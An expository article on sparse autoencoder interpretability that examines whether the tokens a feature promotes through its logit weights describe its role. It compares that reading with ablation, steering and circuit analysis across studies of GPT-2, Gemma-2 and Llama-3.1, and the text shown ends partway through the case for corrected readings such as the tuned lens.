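# When the tokens a sparse autoencoder feature promotes misrepresent its role, and how to check them against circuit analysis

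## What logit weights are and what a circuit-level explanation adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. For language models, one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train to split the model's internal activity into many components, called features. Each feature comes out of training with a number but no name, so someone has to work out what it stands for. A common shortcut is to label a feature by the output tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) it promotes most. For example, a feature that most promotes "her", "she" and "herself" would be labeled a feature for female pronouns.

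Logit weights measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. Later layers also use what the feature contributes, and they can transform it or cancel it. A label based on the tokens the feature directly promotes may therefore misdescribe its role.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents each input token as a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers exchange information. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position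 separately. A layer is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, and to "write" to it when it adds its output.

Because writing is addition, the vector at the end is a sum. If $x$ is the residual stream at some layer, and $g_k(x)$ is the output of a later component $k$, then

$$x_{\text{final}} = x + \sum_k g_k(x).$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns this final vector into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

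### The sparse autoencoder and its two labels

Single neurons make poor units for explaining a model. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. Their working hypothesis was that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a way to search for those combinations. It takes in an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large dictionary:

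$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that helps keep most $z_i$ at zero on any given input. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. The feature adds its decoder direction, $d_i$, to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and subtracted the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding. They trained the autoencoder to minimize the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the activations. Their dictionaries held between 512 and 131,072 features for 512 neurons. The reconstruction never matches $x$ exactly, so $x = \hat{x} + \text{error}$.

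With that training objective, the SAE learns directions that are good for reconstructing activations. The objective doesn't refer to the model's output, so one has to check afterwards whether a given direction also aligns with any output token.

A feature can therefore be labeled in two ways, either by what the texts that activate it most have in common or by the tokens its decoder direction promotes. The two labels can disagree. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open interpretability tools, gave an example from Pythia, a family of open models. One feature was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the language model used to explain it found no interesting pattern in the texts. But the ten tokens the feature promoted most were all forms of "she" and "her".

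Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how much a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. In SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the two averages about 0.8 and drops to about 0.55 in the early layers. In SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values throughout. Knowing when a feature is active therefore gives only partial information about what it contributes, which is a good reason to want a label based on its output.

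### From a decoder direction to a list of tokens

Suppose a feature with decoder direction $d$ has activation $z$ at some layer. The residual stream there contains the vector $z\,d$. If every later component behaved exactly as it would have without the feature, that vector would arrive at the unembedding intact, and since matrix multiplication distributes over sums,

$$W_U(x_{\text{rest}} + z\,d) = W_U\,x_{\text{rest}} + z\,W_U d .$$

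The feature's logit weights are the entries of the vector $W_U d$. Each token has one logit weight, which is the dot product of $d$ with that token's row of the unembedding. The top tokens are those with the highest logit weights, and a feature's page on a site such as Neuronpedia usually shows ten of them.

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, computed logit weights for features in the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Most features had a roughly bell-shaped distribution of logit weights over the vocabulary, with some outliers that often formed a recognisable group. For feature 6649, the tokens at the positive end seemed related to statistics, while those at the negative end had no clear theme, as is often the case. Bloom and Lin also point out that anyone who interprets the logit weights of a multi-layer model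 is implicitly using the logit lens, which means applying the unembedding to an intermediate vector as if no layers followed.

Sometimes no layers follow the one an SAE is trained on. Elhage and colleagues observe that for the last MLP layer of any network, multiplying the layer's output weights by the unembedding gives each neuron's effect on the logits as a simple linear function. They note that this approach becomes more difficult in deeper networks, where one MLP layer affects another. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the only MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, so there were no later layers to account for. Their SAE decomposed the neurons rather than the residual stream, so one first has to multiply $d$ by the MLP's output weights. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the same calculation skips several layers, and how much it leaves out is an open question.

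Real models also put one more step in front of the unembedding. Final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, $s$, and multiplies each axis by a learned gain; the variant called layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean first and adds a learned bias at the end. As Elhage and colleagues show in an appendix, everything here except the division is a fixed affine map, which one can merge into the neighbouring weights. Write $\tilde{W}_U$ for the unembedding with the gain and the mean subtraction merged in, $s$ for the size of the final vector without the feature and $s'$ for its size with it. Adding $z\,d$ while later layers stay as they were then changes the logits by

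$$\frac{z}{s'}\,\tilde{W}_U d \;+\; \left(\frac{1}{s'}-\frac{1}{s}\right)\tilde{W}_U\,x_{\text{final}} .$$

The left term is the logit weights multiplied by a single positive number, so the tokens keep the same order. The right term rescales the logits produced by everything else in the residual stream, and it is zero only if the feature leaves the size of the vector unchanged.

The gain, however, can reorder the list. Suppose two tokens have raw logit weights of 0.8 and 0.5 that depend on different axes, and the gains on those axes are 0.5 and 2. Merging in the gain changes the logit weights to 0.4 and 1.0, which reverses the tokens' order. A list computed from $W_U$ is therefore reliable only if the gain has been merged into $W_U$ first.

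Liu and Deng instead apply the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction alone. This includes the gain but divides by the size of $d$ rather than the size of the whole stream. Dividing by a different positive number doesn't change the ranking within one feature's list, but it does affect comparisons of strength between features. They describe the step as an approximation and check it by rank correlation, finding averages between 0.876 and 0.985. They ran that check on attention scores, so it provides no direct evidence about logit weights.

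### Why only differences between logits count

The softmax gives token $t$ the probability

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}},$$

where $\ell_t$ is its logit. Add a constant $c$ to every logit, and a factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, where it cancels. A feature with a logit weight of 2 on every token in the vocabulary would change nothing at all. Liu and Deng rely on the same fact for the softmax inside attention layers: the average scores they compute for Llama-3.1-8B are almost all negative, which looks wrong at first and has no consequence, because only relative differences matter.

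"Promotes" is therefore a relative word. For a small increase in a feature's activation, and leaving the normalisation aside, the direct path changes the log-probability of token $t$ at the rate

$$w_t - \sum_v p_v\, w_v ,$$

its own logit weight minus the average logit weight, where each token counts in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a feature has logit weights of 3 and 1 on them. The average is 2.8, so the less likely token loses ground at a rate of 1.8 in spite of its positive logit weight. Whether a token on the list actually gains depends on what else is plausible at that point in the text.

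The top token of one contribution to the logits can be a poor guide to what that contribution does for the prediction, even when there are no later layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer trained without normalisation, so that the logits are exactly a sum over three paths. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN", the direct path from the input token gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts the correct ending, "E", because all three paths score it fairly highly.

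### Direct, indirect and total effect

Let $a$ be a change in a feature's activation, so that the residual stream at its layer changes by $a\,d$.

The total effect is the change in the logits when every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change that remains when one holds all those later outputs at their original values and lets only $a\,d$ itself travel to the unembedding. Without normalisation the direct effect is exactly $a\,W_U d$, which makes the logit weights the direct effect per unit of activation. The indirect effect is what the feature causes by altering the later computations:

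$$W_U \sum_k \big[\,g_k(x + a\,d) - g_k(x)\,\big].$$

A feature's total effect is the sum of its direct and indirect effects. EleutherAI's post describes the top promoted tokens as capturing a feature's causal effects, but by these definitions they capture only the direct effect. Bloom and Lin warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits does not capture its whole effect, and they left the question of how misleading the direct effect might be to future work.

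The residual stream at a token position directly affects only the prediction at that position. A feature can affect predictions at later positions only indirectly, through attention heads at those positions that read its output. Logit weights measure only direct effects, so they cannot include this influence.

Two interventions measure total effects. Ablation sets the activation to zero (or to some reference value) and runs the rest of the model. Setting an activation $z$ to zero means $a = -z$, and Liu and Deng do this by subtracting $z\,d$ once from the residual stream at the feature's layer. If a token's logit falls by 2 under ablation, the feature was contributing 2 to it through all routes combined. Steering adds the decoder direction at a strength the experimenter picks, to change the model's behaviour. The two can give different results without either being wrong, because ablation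 measures what the feature was doing on a particular text, while steering measures what its direction can do, possibly at strengths that ordinary text never produces.

### A feature whose list names the wrong token

Take a residual stream with three axes and ignore normalisation. The unembedding reads the token "red" from axis 2 and the token "stop" from axis 3. A feature has the decoder direction

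$$d = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0).$$

Its logit weights are 0.8 for "red" and 0 for "stop". On a feature page it would look like a clean colour feature.

Now suppose two components follow. The first reads the value on axis 1 and adds 5 times that value to axis 3. The second removes 90% of the value on axis 2. When the feature's activation is 1, it contributes 0.6 on axis 1 and 0.8 on axis 2. The first component therefore adds 3.0 to axis 3, and the second adds −0.72 to axis 2, which leaves 0.08. The feature's contribution arrives at the unembedding as $(0.6,\ 0.08,\ 3.0)$.

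| Token | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.8 | −0.72 | 0.08 |
| "stop" | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The logit weights raise the "red" logit by 0.8 relative to "stop", which alone would multiply the odds of "red" against "stop" by about 2.2. In the full model, the feature raises the "stop" logit by 2.92 relative to "red", which multiplies the odds of "stop" against "red" by about 18.5. So the label is wrong, even though every number on the feature page is correct.

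The numbers are invented, but both components are plausible. Later layers compute new things from what earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some parts of trained models erase what other parts wrote to the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and appear to write back a negative copy of what they read. They suggest this may be a kind of memory management, and note that it may happen only in some cases.

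### What a circuit-level explanation adds

Ablating the feature in the toy model would reveal its total effects, 0.08 and 3.0, but not why they occur. From those two numbers alone, one could not tell that "stop" depends on a component that reads axis 1, or predict what happens when that component is responding to other input. A circuit-level explanation describes which earlier parts of the model activate the feature, which later parts read it, and how they produce the output. One can test this explanation by intervening on the links between these parts as well as on the feature. For example, one can hold the component that reads axis 1 at its output from before the ablation and check that the effect on "stop" disappears.

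Elhage and colleagues describe a case from trained models in which outputs alone can't determine an attention head's role. An induction head completes repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. To find that place, it searches information written by a previous token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was. Without knowing that the induction head uses this information, they write, one would "totally misunderstand the role of the previous token head".

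A feature's token list is a small part of a larger table of virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues define a virtual weight between two parts of a model as the product of the first part's output weights and the second part's input weights. It describes how strongly the second part reads the first part's output, however many layers lie between them. Logit weights are the virtual weights from a feature to the output tokens, but the same feature also has virtual weights to every attention head and MLP layer downstream. Liu and Deng compute some of these by multiplying each decoder direction by the weights that determine where the next attention layer attends. They argue that a feature can have a precise role in routing attention without aligning with any recognisable token. Turner and colleagues' full table for a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters contained about 331 million virtual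 weights, which partly explains why people prefer to read a list of ten tokens.

Weights alone do not determine a feature's effect on the output either, because real components are rarely linear. If the component on axis 1 of the toy model instead passed on only what exceeds 0.5, the feature would add 0.5 to "stop" when nothing else was on that axis. If another feature had already put 0.5 there, the same feature would add 3.0, even though its activation and logit weights were unchanged.

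### Three views of the token list

There are three views of how well logit weights show a feature's role. The first is that they describe it fairly in most cases that matter, and that examples like "red" and "stop" are exceptions to watch for. The second is that reading tokens off a direction is sound in principle, but that one should first correct the direction for what later layers do to it on average. The third is that only interventions and circuits establish what a feature does, and that the token list is at best a source of hypotheses. The disagreement depends on three empirical questions: whether the ten top tokens represent the direct effect, which is spread over logit weights for the whole vocabulary; whether the direct effect matches the total effect; and whether a feature has the same effect in every context. Reading the role straight from the list requires answers close to yes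 on all three. A corrected reading allows for a gap between direct and total effect, since it is meant to close that gap, but it applies one average correction everywhere and so requires effects that stay much the same from one text to the next. Where effects vary, one has to measure them on particular inputs, and the results then hold for inputs like those.

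## The case for reading a feature's role from its logit weights

An MLP feature in a one-layer model has no later layers to act through, so its indirect effect is zero and its logit weights give the whole effect, apart from the rescaling that normalisation introduces. The same holds for features in the last MLP layer of a deeper model. The token list is close to exact in these cases, but defending its use for earlier layers requires arguing that it remains a fair description when more layers follow.

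### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because features affect the logits almost linearly in such a model. They still named three ways logit weights could overstate what a feature does. The weights might be too small to matter at the activations the feature reaches. The feature might be active only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely. The linear approximation of layer normalisation might also be poor.

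Bricken and colleagues looked for these problems most closely in a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. Most of the feature's logit weights cluster around zero, and a small cluster of much higher weights seems to consist of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. When they ablated the feature over whole passages, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens, and more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens the feature had made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also held features at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' labels. They concluded that none of the three problems arises in practice.

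Those features were hand-picked because simple rules can recognise their contexts. A broader test used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe each feature from examples of where it is active, and then to judge whether the feature would promote a given token. Half the tokens were the feature's top tokens and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing the answer about half the time and guessing otherwise would also give 74%, so the link between when a feature is active and what it promotes is real but loose. Claude was apparently also given some logit information when it wrote the descriptions, which makes the test less independent than it looks.

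A coherent token list is also evidence of a feature's role because an SAE's training objective doesn't refer to the output, so nothing in it pushes a decoder direction towards tokens that belong together. If a feature's ten highest logit weights, out of many thousands, all fall on Arabic characters, that is very unlikely to be luck, and the SAE can't have learned it from the unembedding. The pattern must come from how the model uses the direction.

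### What the list explains that the activating texts do not

Some features seem strange until one reads the tokens they promote. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Claude described one of them, A/1/1078, as active on "the", especially in materials science writing, which is an odd category for a very small network to devote capacity to.

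The feature is much less odd when read from the output side. It promotes tokens such as " magnetic", " coupling", "electron" and " scattering", and its activation measures how far the MLP moves the logits in that direction. The training data contains many scientific papers, where phrases like "the magnetic" are common, so the texts that activate the feature most strongly show "the" in materials science. On this account, that is just the most common context in which the MLP promotes these tokens, and the feature may well activate in others.

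Feature A/0/341, from a smaller dictionary, gives some support for this reading. It is most active on "the" in mathematical text, and it promotes nouns like "denominator" and adjectives like "latter". But it is also active on words such as "special" and "this", which the label "the in mathematics" would leave as unexplained errors. The label "a noun phrase continues here" covers them, because all of these words can precede the rest of a noun phrase. Larger dictionaries split this feature into more specialised ones that promote tokens from their own fields. A machine learning version promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

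The list can also show why two similar features exist. Two features in one dictionary are active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. One responds more to letters and the other to digits. Their logit weights are largely the same, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits as the next token. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would normally have merged two adjacent digits into a single token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a one-digit token.

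For the last MLP, a nearly linear map connects the neurons' activations to the change in the logits. Splitting the activations into features is therefore almost the same as splitting the change in the logits into parts, and each feature is a direction in which the layer sometimes moves the prediction. The match is imperfect because a small squared error in the activations need not mean a small squared error in the logits. Also, if the MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, its output weights discard part of what the SAE has to reconstruct. The argument doesn't extend to earlier layers.

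### How the practice reached deeper models

Bricken and colleagues published an interactive page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, showing examples of where the feature is active alongside its effect on the logits. In 2024, Bloom and Lin worked with Neuronpedia to produce similar pages for more than 300,000 features in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. These pages show how often a feature is active, which texts it is active on, and what its logit weights are.

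The layout therefore carried over to a 12-layer model, although the reason for trusting the logit weights did not. Bricken and colleagues had noted that the linear structure of their one-layer model might make their results less likely to generalise to deeper ones. One argument for the extension is that the residual stream gives every feature at every depth a direct path to the output, so the direct effect never disappears. Bricken and colleagues mention the abundance of linear paths when they argue that larger activations should have larger effects in deep models too, but they call that argument heuristic and not watertight.

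*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* supplies better evidence that the direct path is worth reading several layers before the end. Instead of looking at ten tokens, Bloom and Lin described the shape of each feature's whole distribution of logit weights. If $w_t$ is the logit weight of token $t$, $\mu$ the mean over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

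The standard deviation measures how spread out the weights are. Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the side of promoted tokens and negative when it is on the side of suppressed tokens. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Two hypothetical features illustrate what skewness and kurtosis measure. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. A feature with a weight of 1 on ten tokens and 0 on the rest has a skewness of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98. A feature with a weight of 1 on half the tokens and −1 on the other half has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A list of the top ten tokens would fully describe the first feature but would leave out nearly all of the second.

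Bloom and Lin found features near both extremes and several kinds in between. They named these kinds after similar classes of neurons in earlier work on GPT-2.

| Class | Shape of the logit weights | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Low standard deviation, very high kurtosis | A few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High positive skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | A recognisable set, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
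| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Pushes down a set of tokens |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Promotes roughly half the vocabulary over the other half, often by initial space or capital letter |

Bloom and Lin also tested whether features favour sets of tokens defined in advance, such as verbs ending in "-ing". Their classes suggest that many features in the middle of a network have a direct effect that a person can describe. But they set no exact thresholds for the classes, and they saw no clear boundary between suppression and partition features. They also didn't study other layers in detail or count the features in each class, so their results show that readable features exist at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but not how common they are.

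### Do the descriptions match what the model writes?

If logit weights capture a feature's role, a description based on them should help someone recognise what the model writes when the feature is turned up. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this on features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. They compared three ways of describing a feature, each of which passed its raw material to the language model GPT-4o mini to be put into words:

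- The usual method takes the texts on which the feature is most active.
- Vocabulary projection takes the 50 tokens with the highest and the 50 with the lowest logit weights.
- Token change runs the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature held at a high value, and takes the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

They scored each description in two ways. To test the input side, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. To test the output side, they had the model continue three open-ended prompts at four steering strengths, which gave 12 short texts per feature. A judge model was then given the description, these texts, and two similar sets made by steering other, random features, and had to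 pick the set that fitted the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input side, and those based on tokens did better on the output side, often by wide margins. For residual stream features in Gemma-2, the judge picked the right texts 56.5% of the time with vocabulary projection, 54.9% with token change and 49.2% with activating texts, each give or take about 2 points. Descriptions that combined the methods did best, at around 66%.

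The near tie between vocabulary projection and token change is the most useful result for defending direct reading. Token change requires running the whole model, so it includes what later layers do with the feature, at least on average. Vocabulary projection needs only one matrix multiplication. If later layers usually redirected what features contribute, token change should have produced clearly better descriptions, but it didn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left token change out of a manual comparison because its descriptions often resembled those from vocabulary projection.

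The absolute scores are less encouraging. If the judge recognised the right texts in some fraction of cases and guessed in the rest, 56.5% means it recognised them about 35% of the time, against about 24% with activating texts. Some of the failures probably come from the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. They also found that vocabulary projection gradually improves from early to later layers. Any description made of tokens will poorly capture features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track position in a text.

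The manual comparison covered 100 Gemma-2 features, each with one description based on the tokens it promotes and another based on the texts that activate it. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the tokens gave a broader version of what the texts had in common. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words to do with war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, there was no clear relation. Since the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, these figures likely overstate how well the two agree across all features.

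They also used the token lists to find inputs for "dead" features, which had never been active on the text used to study them. For each of 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B, they tried up to 1,600 prompts built from the feature's promoted and suppressed tokens or from descriptions of them. This activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, a prompt with the start-of-text marker and one listed token was enough. So a list can identify what activates a feature even when no example is available, but this is evidence about the feature's input rather than its output. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so a feature that detects a word can have that word on its list whatever it does afterwards.

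### Features that detect a word and features that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) start by treating a feature's 20 top tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role". They then measure whether those tokens match the feature's input, its output, or both.

Their input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature is most active that also appear on its list. The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. Of the 20 listed tokens, they take the one that ends up ranked highest. If its rank is $r$ and its probability $p$, they compute

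$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

and the output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it. A token at rank 100 can have a probability of at most 1%, so for any token with a noticeable probability the bracket is very close to 1. In practice, the score is about how probable the intervention makes the best-placed token on the list.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

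A feature at layer 8 shows the early pattern. Its top tokens are all forms of "primary" and its input score is 0.82, so the list matches the texts that activate the feature. Its output score, however, is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The top tokens are forms of the word the feature detects, but steering produces what tends to follow that word. By contrast, a feature at layer 22 has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

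The few features with high input and output scores can mislead in a similar way. One at layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which is much further down the feature's token list. Across the sample, steering with features that had high input scores tended to produce words that often appear next to their top token.

Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of the sample. Even amplifying these features very strongly left each of their 20 top tokens with a probability of no more than about 1%. This is evidence against the claim that the list of top tokens generally describes what a feature does. However, 60% is not a precise estimate of how many lists are wrong, because the amplification may have been too strong for some features and only one prompt was used. Later layers do better, but even there, features that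 passed a strict threshold were noticeably better for steering than the average feature.

To measure steering, Arad and colleagues generated texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 without filtering, and between 1.1 and 1.4 among features with an output score above 0.9. The output score and the count use the same 20 listed tokens, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it shows that a feature's effect on the next token is a good guide to its effect on a short text.

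AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent measure. It scores whether a text contains a given concept, is fluent and follows instructions. With the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower SAE scores reported in the AxBench paper. Simply prompting the model scored above 1.07 at both layers. Still, the gain from filtering suggests that a token list is a better guide to a feature's effect once an intervention has confirmed it.

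### How many lists are coherent

Liu and Deng approached the question from the weights and looked at every feature in every layer of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call a feature semantic if its logit weights pass three tests:

- **Spelling:** the ten top tokens need few single-character edits to turn into one another, as with "http" and "https".
- **Embedding similarity:** the model represents the ten tokens by vectors that point in similar directions.
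- **Concentration:** a softmax over the 100 highest logit weights has low entropy, meaning that a few tokens stand out.

They set the threshold for each test at the median value in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and applied it to all layers. On average across layers, 24.01% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests.

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, so they don't show that a quarter of all features have readable lists. If the cutoffs are set so that each test on its own passes 75% of the reference layer rather than half, the averages rise to about 50% in both models. If each passes only 25%, they fall to about 10%. The spelling test is also strict enough that a list of European capitals would probably fail it, even though a reader would find the list clear.

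The pattern across layers is much less sensitive to the thresholds. Changing them over that same range left the ranking of layers by share almost the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. In both Gemma models the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for reading tokens in and for producing logits, and its early-layer lists are almost never coherent. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both, and its early-layer lists are often coherent. This difference, together with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early Gemma-2 layers, suggests that many of Gemma-2's early lists reflect the words the features detect. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence of a feature's effect on the output in the early layers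 of a model with a shared matrix, but much better evidence in the late layers of either model.

Liu and Deng also used a language model to judge whether a feature's top five tokens share a meaning. Its judgments agreed closely with their three tests, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample contained only features that passed or failed all three tests, which left out borderline cases. The model was given only the tokens, so its judgments could only confirm that a list is coherent.

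### What their ablation shows

To test whether coherent lists predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight layers in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activated it most, cut the text off where the activation peaked, and measured how much the ablation changed the logit of the feature's top token. As a control, they measured the change in the same token's logit after ablating a feature that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

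The semantic feature changed that token's logit more than its control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. In Gemma-2-9B the effect was largest close to the output, at 7.1 logits in layer 40. These are total effects, because every later layer responded to the ablation. They support reading the list because they rule out later layers routinely cancelling the direct effect of such features, at least on the texts that activate them most.

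But much of the gap follows from the design. Liu and Deng chose the token because it has the semantic feature's highest logit weight, and the control feature has no particular connection to it. Any model that lets part of the direct effect through would show some difference. A more demanding test would also measure the control feature on its own top token.

The experiment doesn't show that promoting the token is the feature's main effect either. Take the earlier feature with the decoder direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, and suppose that no later component erases what the feature writes for "red". Ablating the feature would change the "red" logit by 0.8, far more than ablating a typical control would. The feature would therefore pass the test as a "red" feature, even though it raises the "stop" logit by 3.0. To exclude such cases, one would have to compare the change in the top token's logit with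 the changes in all the others.

Liu and Deng also report absolute changes, so a feature counts as a success whether it raises or lowers the logit of its top token. A change in one logit may not alter any probability, since the other logits may have moved by the same amount. They report that ablating semantic features changes the distribution over next tokens far more than ablating the controls, which makes a purely uniform shift unlikely as a general explanation, but that measure doesn't identify which tokens became more or less likely.

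This may be why the early layers of Gemma-2 look good here and bad in Arad and colleagues' work. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.36 logits, which multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 3.9 if the other logits don't change. A token with a probability of one in a million would still be extremely unlikely after such a change, so an output score based on its probability would stay near zero even though the ablation would show a clear effect on its logit.

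The experiment also tested each feature on only one text, the one where it is most active, and the direct effect grows with activation. It didn't cover weaker activations, which may occur in quite different contexts. Features with incoherent lists appear only as controls, measured on another feature's token, so the experiment didn't test their own lists.

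## The case for correcting the reading for later layers

Token lists tend to describe a feature's output less accurately the further the feature is from the end of the network. Defenders of a corrected reading blame the way the list is calculated, not the idea of describing a feature by tokens.

Their remedy is to replace the logit weights $W_U d$ with corrected weights $W_U M_\ell\, d$, where the matrix $M_\ell$ stands in for what the layers after $\ell$ usually do to a direction. For the toy model with the tokens "red" and "stop", the matrix is

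$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)^\top = (0.6,\ 0.08,\ 3.0)^\top .$$

"Stop" now ranks first at 3.0, and "red" drops to 0.08. These values match the total effects exactly because both components of the toy model are linear. Real layers are not linear, so the case for correction depends on where the matrix comes from and how much of the later computation a single matrix can capture.

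### A learned map for each layer

The tuned lens is an early correction of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several models of the time. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next one. It also systematically favoured some tokens, which they measured with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities from the logit lens were 4 to 5 bits away from those of the final layer. By the same measure, the small model Pythia 160M is only 0.0068 bits away from Pythia 12B.

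Part of the trouble is that different layers can represent the same thing in different ways. The tuned lens therefore translates each layer's vectors into the form the final layer uses:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This greatly reduced the systematic bias and gave better predictions than the logit lens at every depth.

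A trained map can predict the output from information the model ignores, so "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also includes a causal test. The test identified the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed them from the model's hidden states. This tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. The test shows that the lens relies on much of what the model relies on, but not that it labels any one direction correctly.

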